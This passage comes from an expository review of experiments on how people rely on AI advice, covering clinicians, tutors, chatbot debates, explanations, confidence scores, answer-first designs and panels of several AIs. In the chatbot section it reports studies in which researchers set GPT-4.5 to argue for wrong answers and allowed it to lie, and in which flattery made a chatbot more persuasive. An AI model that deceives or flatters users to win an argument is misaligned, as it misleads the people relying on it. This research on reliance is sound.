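Radiologists can therefore give an AI's advice too little weight in general and still be misled by it on particular cases. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help. That avoids having to combine the two opinions, but it also gives up any benefit from a doctor noticing the AI's mistakes on the cases assigned to it.

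### Decisions made before the advice arrives

In an emergency, advice can come too late to affect the decision. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested this with 35 clinicians, mostly surgeons and emergency physicians, from six American health systems. The clinicians listened to 12 roughly 90-second accounts of real cases involving injured children. They had until 30 seconds after each account ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery or other treatment.

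Three cases came with no AI help, and three with a display that summarised the patient's condition as the account went on. The other six had the same summary, plus recommendations about transfusion and surgery at the end. Each clinician was due to receive nine right recommendations and three wrong ones. The clinicians knew the system could make mistakes, but not how often.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendations as with no help (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). The summary alone made no significant difference. The timing of the decisions casts doubt on whether the recommendations caused the improvement.

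In 134 of the 408 decisions assigned a recommendation, the clinician had moved on before it appeared. Most of the others had already chosen an answer. Among decisions where the recommendation contradicted that answer, the published counts give:

| Recommendation | Changed to match it | Kept their own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 15 | 51 |
| Wrong | 2 | 29 |

Clinicians who had chosen the wrong treatment took 23% of the right advice and 6% of the wrong advice, compared with 34% and 20% in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets. This suggests that they were very reluctant to take advice and perhaps had some ability to tell good advice from bad, although a result that depends on two decisions could easily be due to chance.

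These changes of mind improved the final total by only 13 correct decisions out of 408, or about three percentage points, while the gap between the two conditions was about nine points. When recommendations were due to appear later, the answers clinicians settled on before the end of the account were already more accurate (64%, compared with 56% with no help), and advice they had not yet seen cannot have caused that difference. The summary is not a convincing explanation either, because accuracy at that stage was only 55% when clinicians had the same summary with no recommendations to follow. Chance or differences between the cases probably account for part of the benefit that Mastrianni and colleagues attribute to the recommendations.

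Giving advice sooner might change more decisions, but a real system would have less information to base it on. Clinicians disagreed about whether they wanted recommendations at all. Eighteen said they had considered them, and twelve said they had ignored them. Some worried about the legal consequences of rejecting a recommendation that later proved right. This worry could push doctors to accept advice they don't believe.

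### Tutors who were no better than lay people

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. After a short lesson, both groups judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, meaning sincere, specific and focused on effort. They judged 20 responses without help and 20 with each of four ways of displaying an AI's verdict. Two experienced tutors and a learning scientist supplied the correct answers, and the AI was right on 16 of each set of 20.

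Chen and colleagues use the traditional convention, which compares only the final answer with the AI's. By that count, the tutors under-relied more (19.5% compared with 13.1%) and the lay people over-relied more (74.4% compared with 66.0%). The condition with no help shows how many of these mistakes people make without an AI:

| | Tutors, no AI | Tutors, AI's verdict shown | Lay people, no AI | Lay people, AI's verdict shown |
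|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on items the AI got right | 25.1% | 20.6% | 22.3% | 13.4% |
| Wrong on items the AI got wrong | 51.6% | 66.0% | 53.6% | 75.5% |
| Correct overall | 69.6% | 70.3% | 71.4% | 74.2% |

Most of the errors that look like over-reliance would have happened anyway, because the items the AI got wrong were also hard for people. Seeing the AI's verdict raised the error rate on those items by 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 points for lay people. On the items the AI got right, seeing its verdict prevented twice as many errors among lay people as among tutors. The AI got four times as many items right as wrong, so lay people gained more overall.

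The tutors' caution resembles that of the national security experts who discounted algorithmic forecasts and the veteran Diplomacy players who rejected nearly all of their adviser's suggestions. But the tutors had no advantage in skill to justify their caution, since they were no more accurate than the lay people when both groups worked alone. They may have been more confident because the task belonged to their profession, but Chen and colleagues did not measure confidence. The tutors were also younger, with an average age of 22, compared with 39 for the lay people.

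Neither group matched the AI's 80%. The correct answers came from a few experts' judgement of good praise, and the experiment did not measure whether students benefited from the praise, so the result does not mean that schools should let the AI decide alone.

### Why override rates are hard to interpret

Once an aid is in use, the easiest figure to collect is how often people override it. Suppose three hospital wards each receive 100 alerts about possible drug interactions, of which 40 are warranted and 60 are needless. In each ward, the doctors override 60 of the 100.

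| Ward | Needless alerts overridden | Warranted alerts overridden | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 100 |
| B | 36 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 52 |
| C | 20 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 20 |

Doctors override 60% of alerts in all three wards. Those in ward A make no mistakes, those in ward B take no account of whether an alert is warranted, and those in ward C reject every alert they should follow. A manager who sees only the 60% might decide that doctors have stopped paying attention and make the alerts harder to dismiss, which would be a mistake in ward A.

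It helps to know how often the alerts are right. If *W* of *N* alerts are needless and doctors override *O* of them, the number of correct overrides must satisfy

$$\max(0,\; O + W - N) \;\leq\; \text{correct overrides} \;\leq\; \min(O,\; W)$$

In these wards, anywhere from 20 to 60 of the 60 overrides could be correct. If 95 of the 100 alerts were needless, at least 55 of the overrides would be correct. The override rate is therefore much more informative when the aid is nearly always right or nearly always wrong than when it is in between.

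It is often hard to tell whether an alert was right. A doctor who overrides a warning and sees no harm may have been right, or the patient may have been lucky. Treatment records can also be a poor test, because they reflect the decision being judged. In the emergency-care experiment, the correct answer about brain surgery was whether the child had received it. If a hospital judged overrides the same way, every override of advice to operate would count as correct, because no operation took place. For transfusions, the researchers used a better method, having two physicians review each case independently and dropping the cases on which the physicians disagreed.

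Override logs also don't record errors of omission, since a doctor cannot override an alert that never appeared. And a doctor who accepts an alert may have planned to do the same thing anyway. To measure reliance properly, a hospital could have reviewers judge a random sample of cases, including some that triggered no alert, without telling them what the aid recommended or what the doctor did. If the aid's benefit is still uncertain, the hospital could also run the software on every case but show its alerts for only a random half. Comparing the two halves would show which decisions the alerts changed, and the reviewers' judgments would show whether those changes were improvements.

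## Experiments with conversational AI

A hospital alert gives a doctor a warning and perhaps a reason for it, while a chatbot can also defend its advice in conversation. It can work through the arithmetic, concede part of an objection, compliment the user's question and then return to its original answer. This exchange might help people judge advice, since questioning may expose a bad argument. It might also hide mistakes, because a chatbot can give plausible reasons for wrong answers.

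### Five conversations with an adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied whether people learn how far to rely on an AI assistant. They ran four preregistered experiments, recording their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. One question was which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forwards (the answer is forwards). Participants got about half of the questions right, no better than guessing.

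Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired. The researchers told it which answer to defend and allowed it to lie. On the first four questions, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

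Students saw the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment (123 students) but not in the second (128 students). In both, the fifth question was one the student had been unsure about. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or no feedback. Its fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser was always wrong about it. Some of these students saw only a one-line hint with the AI's answer.

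| Switched to the AI's answer on the fifth question | AI right on the first four | AI wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure, conversation, feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure, conversation, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and right, conversation, feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and right, conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Confident and right, hint, feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Confident and right, hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

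With feedback, people followed an adviser with a good record much more often than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the record made no detectable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance.

Everyone in that group started with the right answer, and 67% gave it up, so the figure does not show good reliance. The students still had good reason to switch, because the adviser had been right four times out of four, while the researchers had chosen the questions so that each student's own first answers were right only twice.

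Feedback therefore helped people whose adviser had been wrong all along, cutting switching from 48% to 21%. It seems to have hurt people with a reliable adviser, who switched more often with feedback than without it. Knowing an adviser's record protects people from consistently bad advice, but it also makes them more vulnerable to an adviser who turns bad later, as Aphyer planned to do in deception chess.

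People also adjusted less than the feedback justified. In the first experiment, 61% of unsure participants switched to the answer of an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. The same participants rated that adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, and thought it was about as likely to be making honest mistakes as to have been told to mislead them.

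### Noticing a bad argument without doubting the adviser

People without feedback could often tell when the chatbot was arguing for a wrong answer. In the third experiment, when the chatbot disagreed with them on one of the first four questions, 81% switched if it was defending the right answer and 48% if it was defending a wrong one. That gives a *d′* of about 0.93, roughly twice the figure for Berger and colleagues' ten datasets. When people got one-line hints instead, 25% switched to right answers and 32% to wrong ones, so the conversation seems to have helped people judge the advice.

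But people who had resisted false arguments were no more sceptical on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

Conversation helped mainly when people already had a firm opinion. Across the four experiments, the chatbot's advantage when it argued for the correct answer was about one percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their first answer, and about 17 points among people who were 90% confident. People often consult a chatbot because they don't know the answer, which is when this advantage was smallest.

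It may also be weaker against better models. GPT-4.5 backed down in 8% of its conversations in the third experiment, nearly always when defending a false answer. GPT-5, which replaced it in the fourth experiment, never did. On the final question in the fourth experiment, 78% of people switched when GPT-5 was right and 63% when it was wrong, which gives a *d′* of about 0.44. That experiment also used different participants and dropped some questions, so the change of model may not explain the whole difference.

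The claim that people need ground-truth feedback to adjust their reliance does not hold in every setting. The researchers arranged the first four questions so that the adviser agreed with each participant exactly twice, whether it was always right or always wrong. Participants therefore couldn't judge the adviser by how often it agreed with them, as people often can. For example, a strong chess player using a bad program would soon see it reject obviously good moves, even without being told the correct answers. Jones and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people did learn an adviser's quality without feedback. In one, the advice was a numerical estimate, so people could recognise a bad adviser by its wild guesses. In the other, people came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them.

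Feedback therefore matters most when people know too little to check the advice themselves, but it is often missing in those cases. The results of financial or career advice may take years to appear and depend on many other things, and some questions about history or personal relationships never get a definite answer.

### Chatbots compared with human advisers

In the fourth experiment, 263 people recruited online took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and all of them got feedback. Over the five conversations, they ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was GPT-5 and 65% of the time when it was a person. These figures include questions on which the adviser agreed with them from the start. On the last question, where the adviser always disagreed, the published averages imply that about 71% switched to the chatbot's answer and 48% to the person's.

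This is weak evidence that people prefer machines as such. The researchers called both kinds of adviser "an advisor", although 94% of those who talked to the chatbot correctly guessed what it was. The human advisers were ordinary participants who had to defend whichever answer they were given, and a physics teacher might have done as well as GPT-5. The human advisers' messages were about a quarter as long as the chatbot's, and they used mathematics in 13% of conversations, compared with 59% for the chatbot. Even when defending the correct answer, they said something false in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the chatbot.

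Past accuracy made more difference to whether participants followed a chatbot than to whether they followed a human adviser. On the last question, 90% changed their answer on the advice of a chatbot that had always been right, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. Jones and colleagues suggest that human advisers may not have received credit for a correct answer if they explained it poorly.

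In the first conversation, 83% of people who disagreed with the chatbot switched to its answer. The share rose to 90% after four right answers, but the increase was not statistically significant, and Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and is lost rather than gained. The evidence that people lose trust after errors is stronger than the evidence that they gain none after right answers. The initial 83% left little room for an increase, and in a later comparison that better matched how often the chatbot was defending the correct answer, the share rose from 74% to 90%.

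Flattery may make a chatbot more persuasive. When its first message flattered the participant, the odds that it would win the argument were about 2.5 times as high, after adjusting for how the participant opened the conversation. The study did not assign flattery at random, so the chatbot may have flattered people who already seemed easy to persuade. People who said they enjoyed hard thinking were more difficult to persuade, but those who claimed expertise in the subject were not.

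### When people choose whether to ask

In three experiments reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), 1,372 people solved seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer, and they could decide when to consult the AI. One of Jones and colleagues' questions works the same way. A sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, so when is the jar half full? The answer is day 9, though day 5 comes to mind first.

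Participants with AI access could open a chatbot based on GPT-4o beside the puzzles. The researchers had secretly set it to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on others, at random. It gave a short explanation in both cases.

In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People with a chatbot were also more confident in their answers overall (77%, compared with 65%).

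The 80% includes people who would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway, so the differences in accuracy better measure the chatbot's influence. If the chatbot affected only the puzzles on which people consulted it, consulting it raised accuracy by about 46 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered accuracy by about 27 points when the chatbot was wrong.

Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They infer the lack of scrutiny from people's answers, so someone who thought hard and made the same mistake as the chatbot would also count as surrendering.

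The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit made them less accurate but did not detectably change how selective they were about following the chatbot. The third tested a remedy by giving half of the participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and telling them immediately whether each answer was right.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
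|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was wrong | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Puzzles solved without a chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Puzzles solved when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Puzzles solved when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

The first two rows show a large improvement in discrimination, with *d′* rising from about 0.31 to 1.22. However, the other rows suggest that people mostly got better at the puzzles. Without the chatbot, those who got payment and feedback solved 22 percentage points more. A wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 12 points in the group without payment and by 19 points in the group with it, so there is no sign that the remedy reduced the harm. (The figures for solving without a chatbot come from one puzzle per person, so the difference between 12 and 19 could be due to chance.)

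People in this experiment could learn from the feedback that the chatbot was often wrong, but not which of its answers to doubt, because its errors were random. The feedback and the money together also gave them a reason to work harder. The same people received both, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the feedback from that of the money.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

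Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, went further by choosing questions that their AI almost always got wrong. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer.

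Among people who were not paid for accuracy, those with access to AI advice answered correctly 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those without it. People with access must therefore have abandoned some answers they would otherwise have got right. In the one experiment that asked about confidence, people who were not paid for accuracy reported an average of 75.9 out of 100 with AI access and 29.6 without it.

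People with AI access were also much less likely to admit that they didn't know. In the first experiment, they declined to answer 6% of the time, compared with 36% for people without it. The result was similar when the advice appeared automatically.

Paying participants for correct answers helped a little. In the experiment that measured confidence, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer. Those with AI access asked for advice slightly less often than unpaid participants did, and gave 17% correct answers, compared with 10%. But the published averages imply that they lost about 38 cents over the six questions, while paid participants without AI lost about 8 cents.

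### Is it sensible to follow a chatbot outside the laboratory?

The main objection to these experiments is that their chatbots were wrong far more often than the ones people normally use. Marcoccia and colleagues found that other leading models often answered five of their six film questions correctly. A person who has used a reliable chatbot for months has good reason to follow it on an unfamiliar topic. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". In an interview for Dolan's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (2026), Shaw called the experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of everyday use.

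Shaw and Nave's own numbers support the objection. If the chatbot is right on a share *p* of the puzzles and people use it as they did in the first experiment, their accuracy is

$$71.0\,p + 31.5\,(1 - p)$$

When *p* is about 0.36, this equals the 45.8% that people achieved alone. Access to the chatbot would therefore help on average even if it were wrong on most puzzles. A chatbot that was right 95% of the time would bring accuracy to 69%.

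Past experience could justify following an adviser that has just been wrong four times. Suppose someone's experience with chatbots counts as ten earlier answers, nine of them right. After four errors, the record is nine right out of 14, or 64%, which is still better than a coin flip on a question the person knows nothing about.

Rejecting correct advice can also become the more common mistake when the AI makes fewer errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI was right 75% of the time, and about two-thirds of participants' overrides rejected correct advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with AI help. They missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt correct advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. The rate at which they were misled rose above 10% when two AIs gave the same wrong answer.

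The objection is a good reason not to use the error rates in these experiments to predict how often chatbots mislead people in daily life, but it does not account for the participants' failure to adapt. Habitually following a chatbot is sensible only while it is good at the kind of question being asked, and Jones and colleagues' participants did not find out when that stopped being true unless someone gave them the answers. A chatbot that is right about most things may still be nearly always wrong about minor details in little-known films, and people who ask about those details are unlikely to notice.

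Someone who follows an AI because it is usually right should still be less confident in the answers it is likely to get wrong. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right, so their confidence did little to help them decide which answers to check.

None of the three papers tested a chatbot that made only occasional mistakes. Researchers could do this by recording each person's first answers and assigning that person to a chatbot that is wrong 5%, 20% or 50% of the time. Even at 5%, 500 people answering 20 questions each would see about 500 wrong answers in total, enough to measure how often people catch rare errors.

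## Experiments that change how the advice is shown

Designers often can't make an AI more accurate, but they can change how its advice is shown. They can add reasons, state how confident the AI is, hold the answer back until the person has thought about the case, or show several AI opinions at once. If people then make better decisions, they may have become better at spotting bad advice, or they may just be following the advice more often, whether it is right or wrong.

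### Explanations that persuade and explanations people can check

An explanation could help people reject a bad recommendation by exposing a bad reason for it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 people. The tasks were to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive and to answer law-school admission test questions. The researchers chose examples on which the AI and unaided people did about equally well, so copying the AI would help little. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words from the review or a short argument for the answer.

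On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, better than either. Those who also saw the words behind the AI's answer scored 88%. Explanations made no detectable difference to overall accuracy on this task, the book reviews or the law questions. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, because people accepted more of its advice in both cases. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes there and learned to discount its advice.

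The researchers also tried highlighting the case for the opposite answer whenever the AI was less confident than usual. People then agreed with the AI's less confident answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Even in the less confident half of the AI's answers about the reviews, 18 of 25 were right, so doubting all of them would have caused more mistakes than it prevented.

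In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations fail when checking them takes as much effort as doing the task. They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time, and some participants also saw its suggested path highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

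In the first experiment, with 340 people, highlighting the path reduced how often people accepted a wrong exit in the largest mazes (50 squares by 50), but not detectably in small or medium ones. Solving such a large maze is slow, but checking whether a highlighted line crosses a wall is fairly quick. Written directions for the same path ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation. When the researchers coloured the part of the path beyond the wall blue, none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

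People also accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus for a correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. At the lower bonus, someone who expected the AI to be wrong on one maze in five, as it had been in practice, would gain an average of 0.2 cents from a conclusive check, too little to get most people to search a large maze. At the higher bonus, the average gain would be 10 cents.

Highlighting the path also raised overall accuracy in the largest mazes. The AI was right 80% of the time, so rejecting more suggestions at random would not have raised accuracy, and people were probably catching actual mistakes. But every wrong suggestion in this experiment came with a visible flaw, whereas an AI's argument for a wrong medical diagnosis may contain no flaw that the patient can see.

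Vasconcelos and colleagues compare highlighting the path to showing the moves a chess program predicts will follow its suggestion. Those moves are easy to check for the pawn on c7, but a sequence of many moves is much harder to check.

### Explanations that people barely read

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted which university students would drop out. Participants answered, saw an AI's suggestion and answered again. The AI was right on 11 of the 15 cases. When it contradicted their first answer, people switched 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. That gives a *d′* of about 0.36, slightly lower than in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets. Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about what copying the AI would have achieved.

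Some participants saw no explanation, and others saw the same kind of information presented as highlighted data, a bar chart or text. Among people with no previous experience of AI, those who read a text explanation switched 77% of the time when the advice was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong. For experienced people who read a text explanation, the figures were 51% and 37%. These comparisons were exploratory. The researchers also tested the charts and text in a second round with a different AI, so some of the differences between formats may come from which cases each AI got wrong.

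To test their assumption that people would read the explanations, the researchers hid an instruction in one of them telling participants to choose the incorrect answer, and 87% missed it. In that case, the AI had agreed with everyone's first answer, so participants had little reason to read further. In general, people spent about half as long on a suggestion that agreed with them as on one that did not. This saves time, but it makes explanations unlikely to reveal mistakes that the person and the AI share.

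Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered a question three times. They got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing its explanation, although their confidence rose. Judging from the published statistics, only about 27 people took part. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a larger study of 301 people by Steyvers and colleagues, in which longer explanations raised confidence in the AI's answers but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

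### Stating how confident the AI is

A confidence score could help people decide which answers to doubt if the AI is more often right when it reports high confidence. Many AI systems report too much confidence, so *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for this.

The 200 participants watched coloured dots for one second, then saw an AI's claim about which colour was more common and its stated confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The two colours were equally common, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time. With an overconfident AI, the best rule was to accept its claim only when its stated confidence was above about 75%.

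| The AI's stated confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

With the standard scores, people accepted 90% of right answers, up from 72%, and 18% of wrong ones, down from 48%. Their *d′* rose from about 0.6 to 2.2, far higher than in most experiments on advice. With the scores reversed, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern.

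Li and Steyvers describe how people convert the AI's stated confidence, *c*, into their own estimate that it is right, *v*:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here *b* is general trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly the person responds to the stated confidence. At the start, *b* averaged 0.60 and *w* averaged 0.69. Someone with these values treats a stated confidence of 50% as a 65% chance that the AI is right, and 10% as a 29% chance. After each result, *b* and *w* change in proportion to how surprising the result was. A person dealing with an overconfident AI mainly needs to lower *b*. If the confidence scores are reversed, *w* has to become negative, which means the person must stop taking high confidence as a sign that the AI is right.

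The experiment shows that people can learn to interpret a biased score, but the conditions were very favourable. Anyone who used the scores perfectly could have judged 97% of the AI's answers correctly, and few real systems produce scores that identify their mistakes that reliably. Participants also received feedback every time and had no opinion of their own to defend.

The evidence from more ordinary tasks is weaker. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' experiment did well with confidence scores, but the researchers had first corrected the scores for the reviews to match the AI's accuracy more closely. The experiment also had no group that saw the AI's answers without its confidence, so it cannot show how much the scores helped. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether teams switched to its answer, and the influence of that confidence depended substantially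 on the quality of the explanation.

### Making people answer first or wait

People may check advice more carefully if they have already thought about the case. Interface researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for designs that encourage people to think first. The chess alerts that marked a critical moment without revealing the best move worked on a similar principle.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a replacement. An AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements. Some participants saw its advice immediately. Others had to answer before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it or click a button to request it. The researchers found no significant differences among these three designs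 and combined the results from all three.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but people who saw wrong advice still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72% with immediate advice to 67% with forcing. Right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, so this small loss cancelled most of the gain from reducing over-reliance.

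Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 compared with 2.64 out of 5). They trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 compared with 3.91) and were slightly less willing to use the system often (3.62 compared with 3.78), but neither difference was statistically significant. People who trusted the system less or liked it less did better when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues see this as a trade-off between effective and popular designs, though people who already distrusted AI would also have rejected more of its mistakes.

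The researchers also report that forcing mostly helped people who enjoy hard thinking. This was true when they counted an answer as correct only if it had both the right ingredient and the best replacement. But when the AI was wrong, both groups improved by a similar amount at finding the ingredient alone, from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy hard thinking and from 9% to 26% among the rest.

Forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions research in which forcing made automation bias worse. People may also become attached to an answer they have worked on. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, participants who spent longer on their first answer were less likely to switch, though the experiment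 cannot show whether the extra time caused this.

Most judge–adviser experiments already make people answer before they see the advice, and participants still misjudge much of it. Requiring a first answer is therefore not enough to make people rely on advice well.

### Splitting one recommendation by type of data

An AI that combines several types of data could also show the verdict it reaches from each type alone. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. GPT-5.1 assessed each car three times, from its photographs, from its specifications and from both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict, some also saw the two separate verdicts, and half of each group saw explanations. Each person judged 16 cars, and the combined verdict was right for 75% of them.

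Appropriate reliance, which here means the share of correct final decisions, rose from 61.8% with the simplest interface to 66.9% with the fullest. But copying the AI would have scored 75%. Across all four interfaces, people overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. Since the advice was right in 75% of trials and wrong in 25%, the override rates within each kind were

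$$\frac{20.8}{75} = 27.7\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{9.7}{25} = 38.8\%$$

People therefore had some ability to recognise wrong advice, but they still followed 61% of it. The same calculation for each interface shows what changed:

| Interface | Correct decisions | Right advice overridden | Wrong advice overridden | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict only | 61.8% | 32% | 44% | 0.31 |
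| With separate verdicts | 63.1% | 28% | 36% | 0.24 |
| With explanation | 63.9% | 28% | 40% | 0.33 |
| With separate verdicts and explanations | 66.9% | 23% | 35% | 0.38 |

People overrode both right and wrong advice less often with the fullest interface than with the simplest, and the share of advice they followed rose from 64.9% to 74.1%. The rise in *d′* from 0.31 to 0.38 could easily be due to chance. If people had simply followed 9.2 percentage points more of both right and wrong advice, they would have gained 6.9 points of accuracy from the right advice and lost 2.3 from the wrong advice. The net gain of 4.6 points accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

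When the separate verdicts on a car agreed, showing them raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but cut the share of wrong advice they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them had almost no effect on people's decisions.

The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed, so agreement was no reason for extra confidence. Participants did not know this and received no feedback. Their response was understandable, because agreement between two sources is often a good sign in everyday life. The experiment cannot show whether people would use disagreement as a warning if it did predict mistakes.

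### Panels of AI advisers

Several advisers can be more accurate than one if they make different mistakes. If three independent advisers are each right 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers, their majority is right 78% of the time, and when all three agree, they are right 93% of the time. Advisers that make the same mistakes help much less, and people may follow them just because they agree.

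Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, showed 260 people advice from one, three or five AIs. Each person made 50 predictions about one subject: people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend or whether someone would want a second date. They answered before and after seeing the advice. Every AI was 70% accurate, but they were all trained on the same data, so their mistakes were probably not independent.

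People made better decisions with three AIs than with one on income (73.7% compared with 70.6%) and dating (a median of 68% compared with 64%), but there was no detectable difference on reoffending. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. The researchers conclude that larger panels bring no benefit, but with only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a small one.

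How far the AIs agreed with one another had a much larger effect. With three AIs, people switched to the majority's answer at these rates when it contradicted their own:

| Task | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Two to one and right | Two to one and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

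People followed unanimous panels much more often than divided ones, but were poor at telling when either was wrong. Following a unanimous panel was still often sensible, because these panels were right more often than people were on their own. People's accuracy rose after unanimous advice on reoffending and dating, but not on income.

Tsuchiya and Baba recommend showing minority opinions because a single dissenting AI made people less likely to follow the majority. In panels of five, one dissenter reduced switching to the majority's answer from 67% to 38% in the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% in the dating task. But it also made people reject more good advice. In the reoffending task, they followed 68% of correct advice when the panel was unanimous and only 35% when one AI disagreed.

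The researchers attribute part of the effect of agreement to pressure to conform. Some participants described feeling pushed by repeated opinions, but average ratings of pressure were only 1.1 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and they were not consistently higher with several AIs than with one. Most people may have treated agreement as evidence that the advice was right. The researchers also gave a panel of three AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone, and tested it on another 88 people. If social pressure were a major cause, people should have followed this panel's advice more often, but the changes had no detectable effect.

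## Whether people learn from AI advice or come to depend on it

The experiments on how to show advice tested people while they still had it. A club player who copies an engine's every move will play like the engine, whether they are learning from the moves or have stopped thinking about the position. To find out which, a researcher has to test the player without the engine.

A comparison group then shows whether players learned less than they would have without the AI. Suppose players can solve 40 puzzles out of 100 before a course. Afterwards, those who trained with an AI solve 50 alone, and those who trained without one solve 60. The AI group improved half as much as the other group, but it did not lose any skill. Showing a loss would require different evidence, such as a score below 40 after the course.

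### Professional Go after AlphaGo

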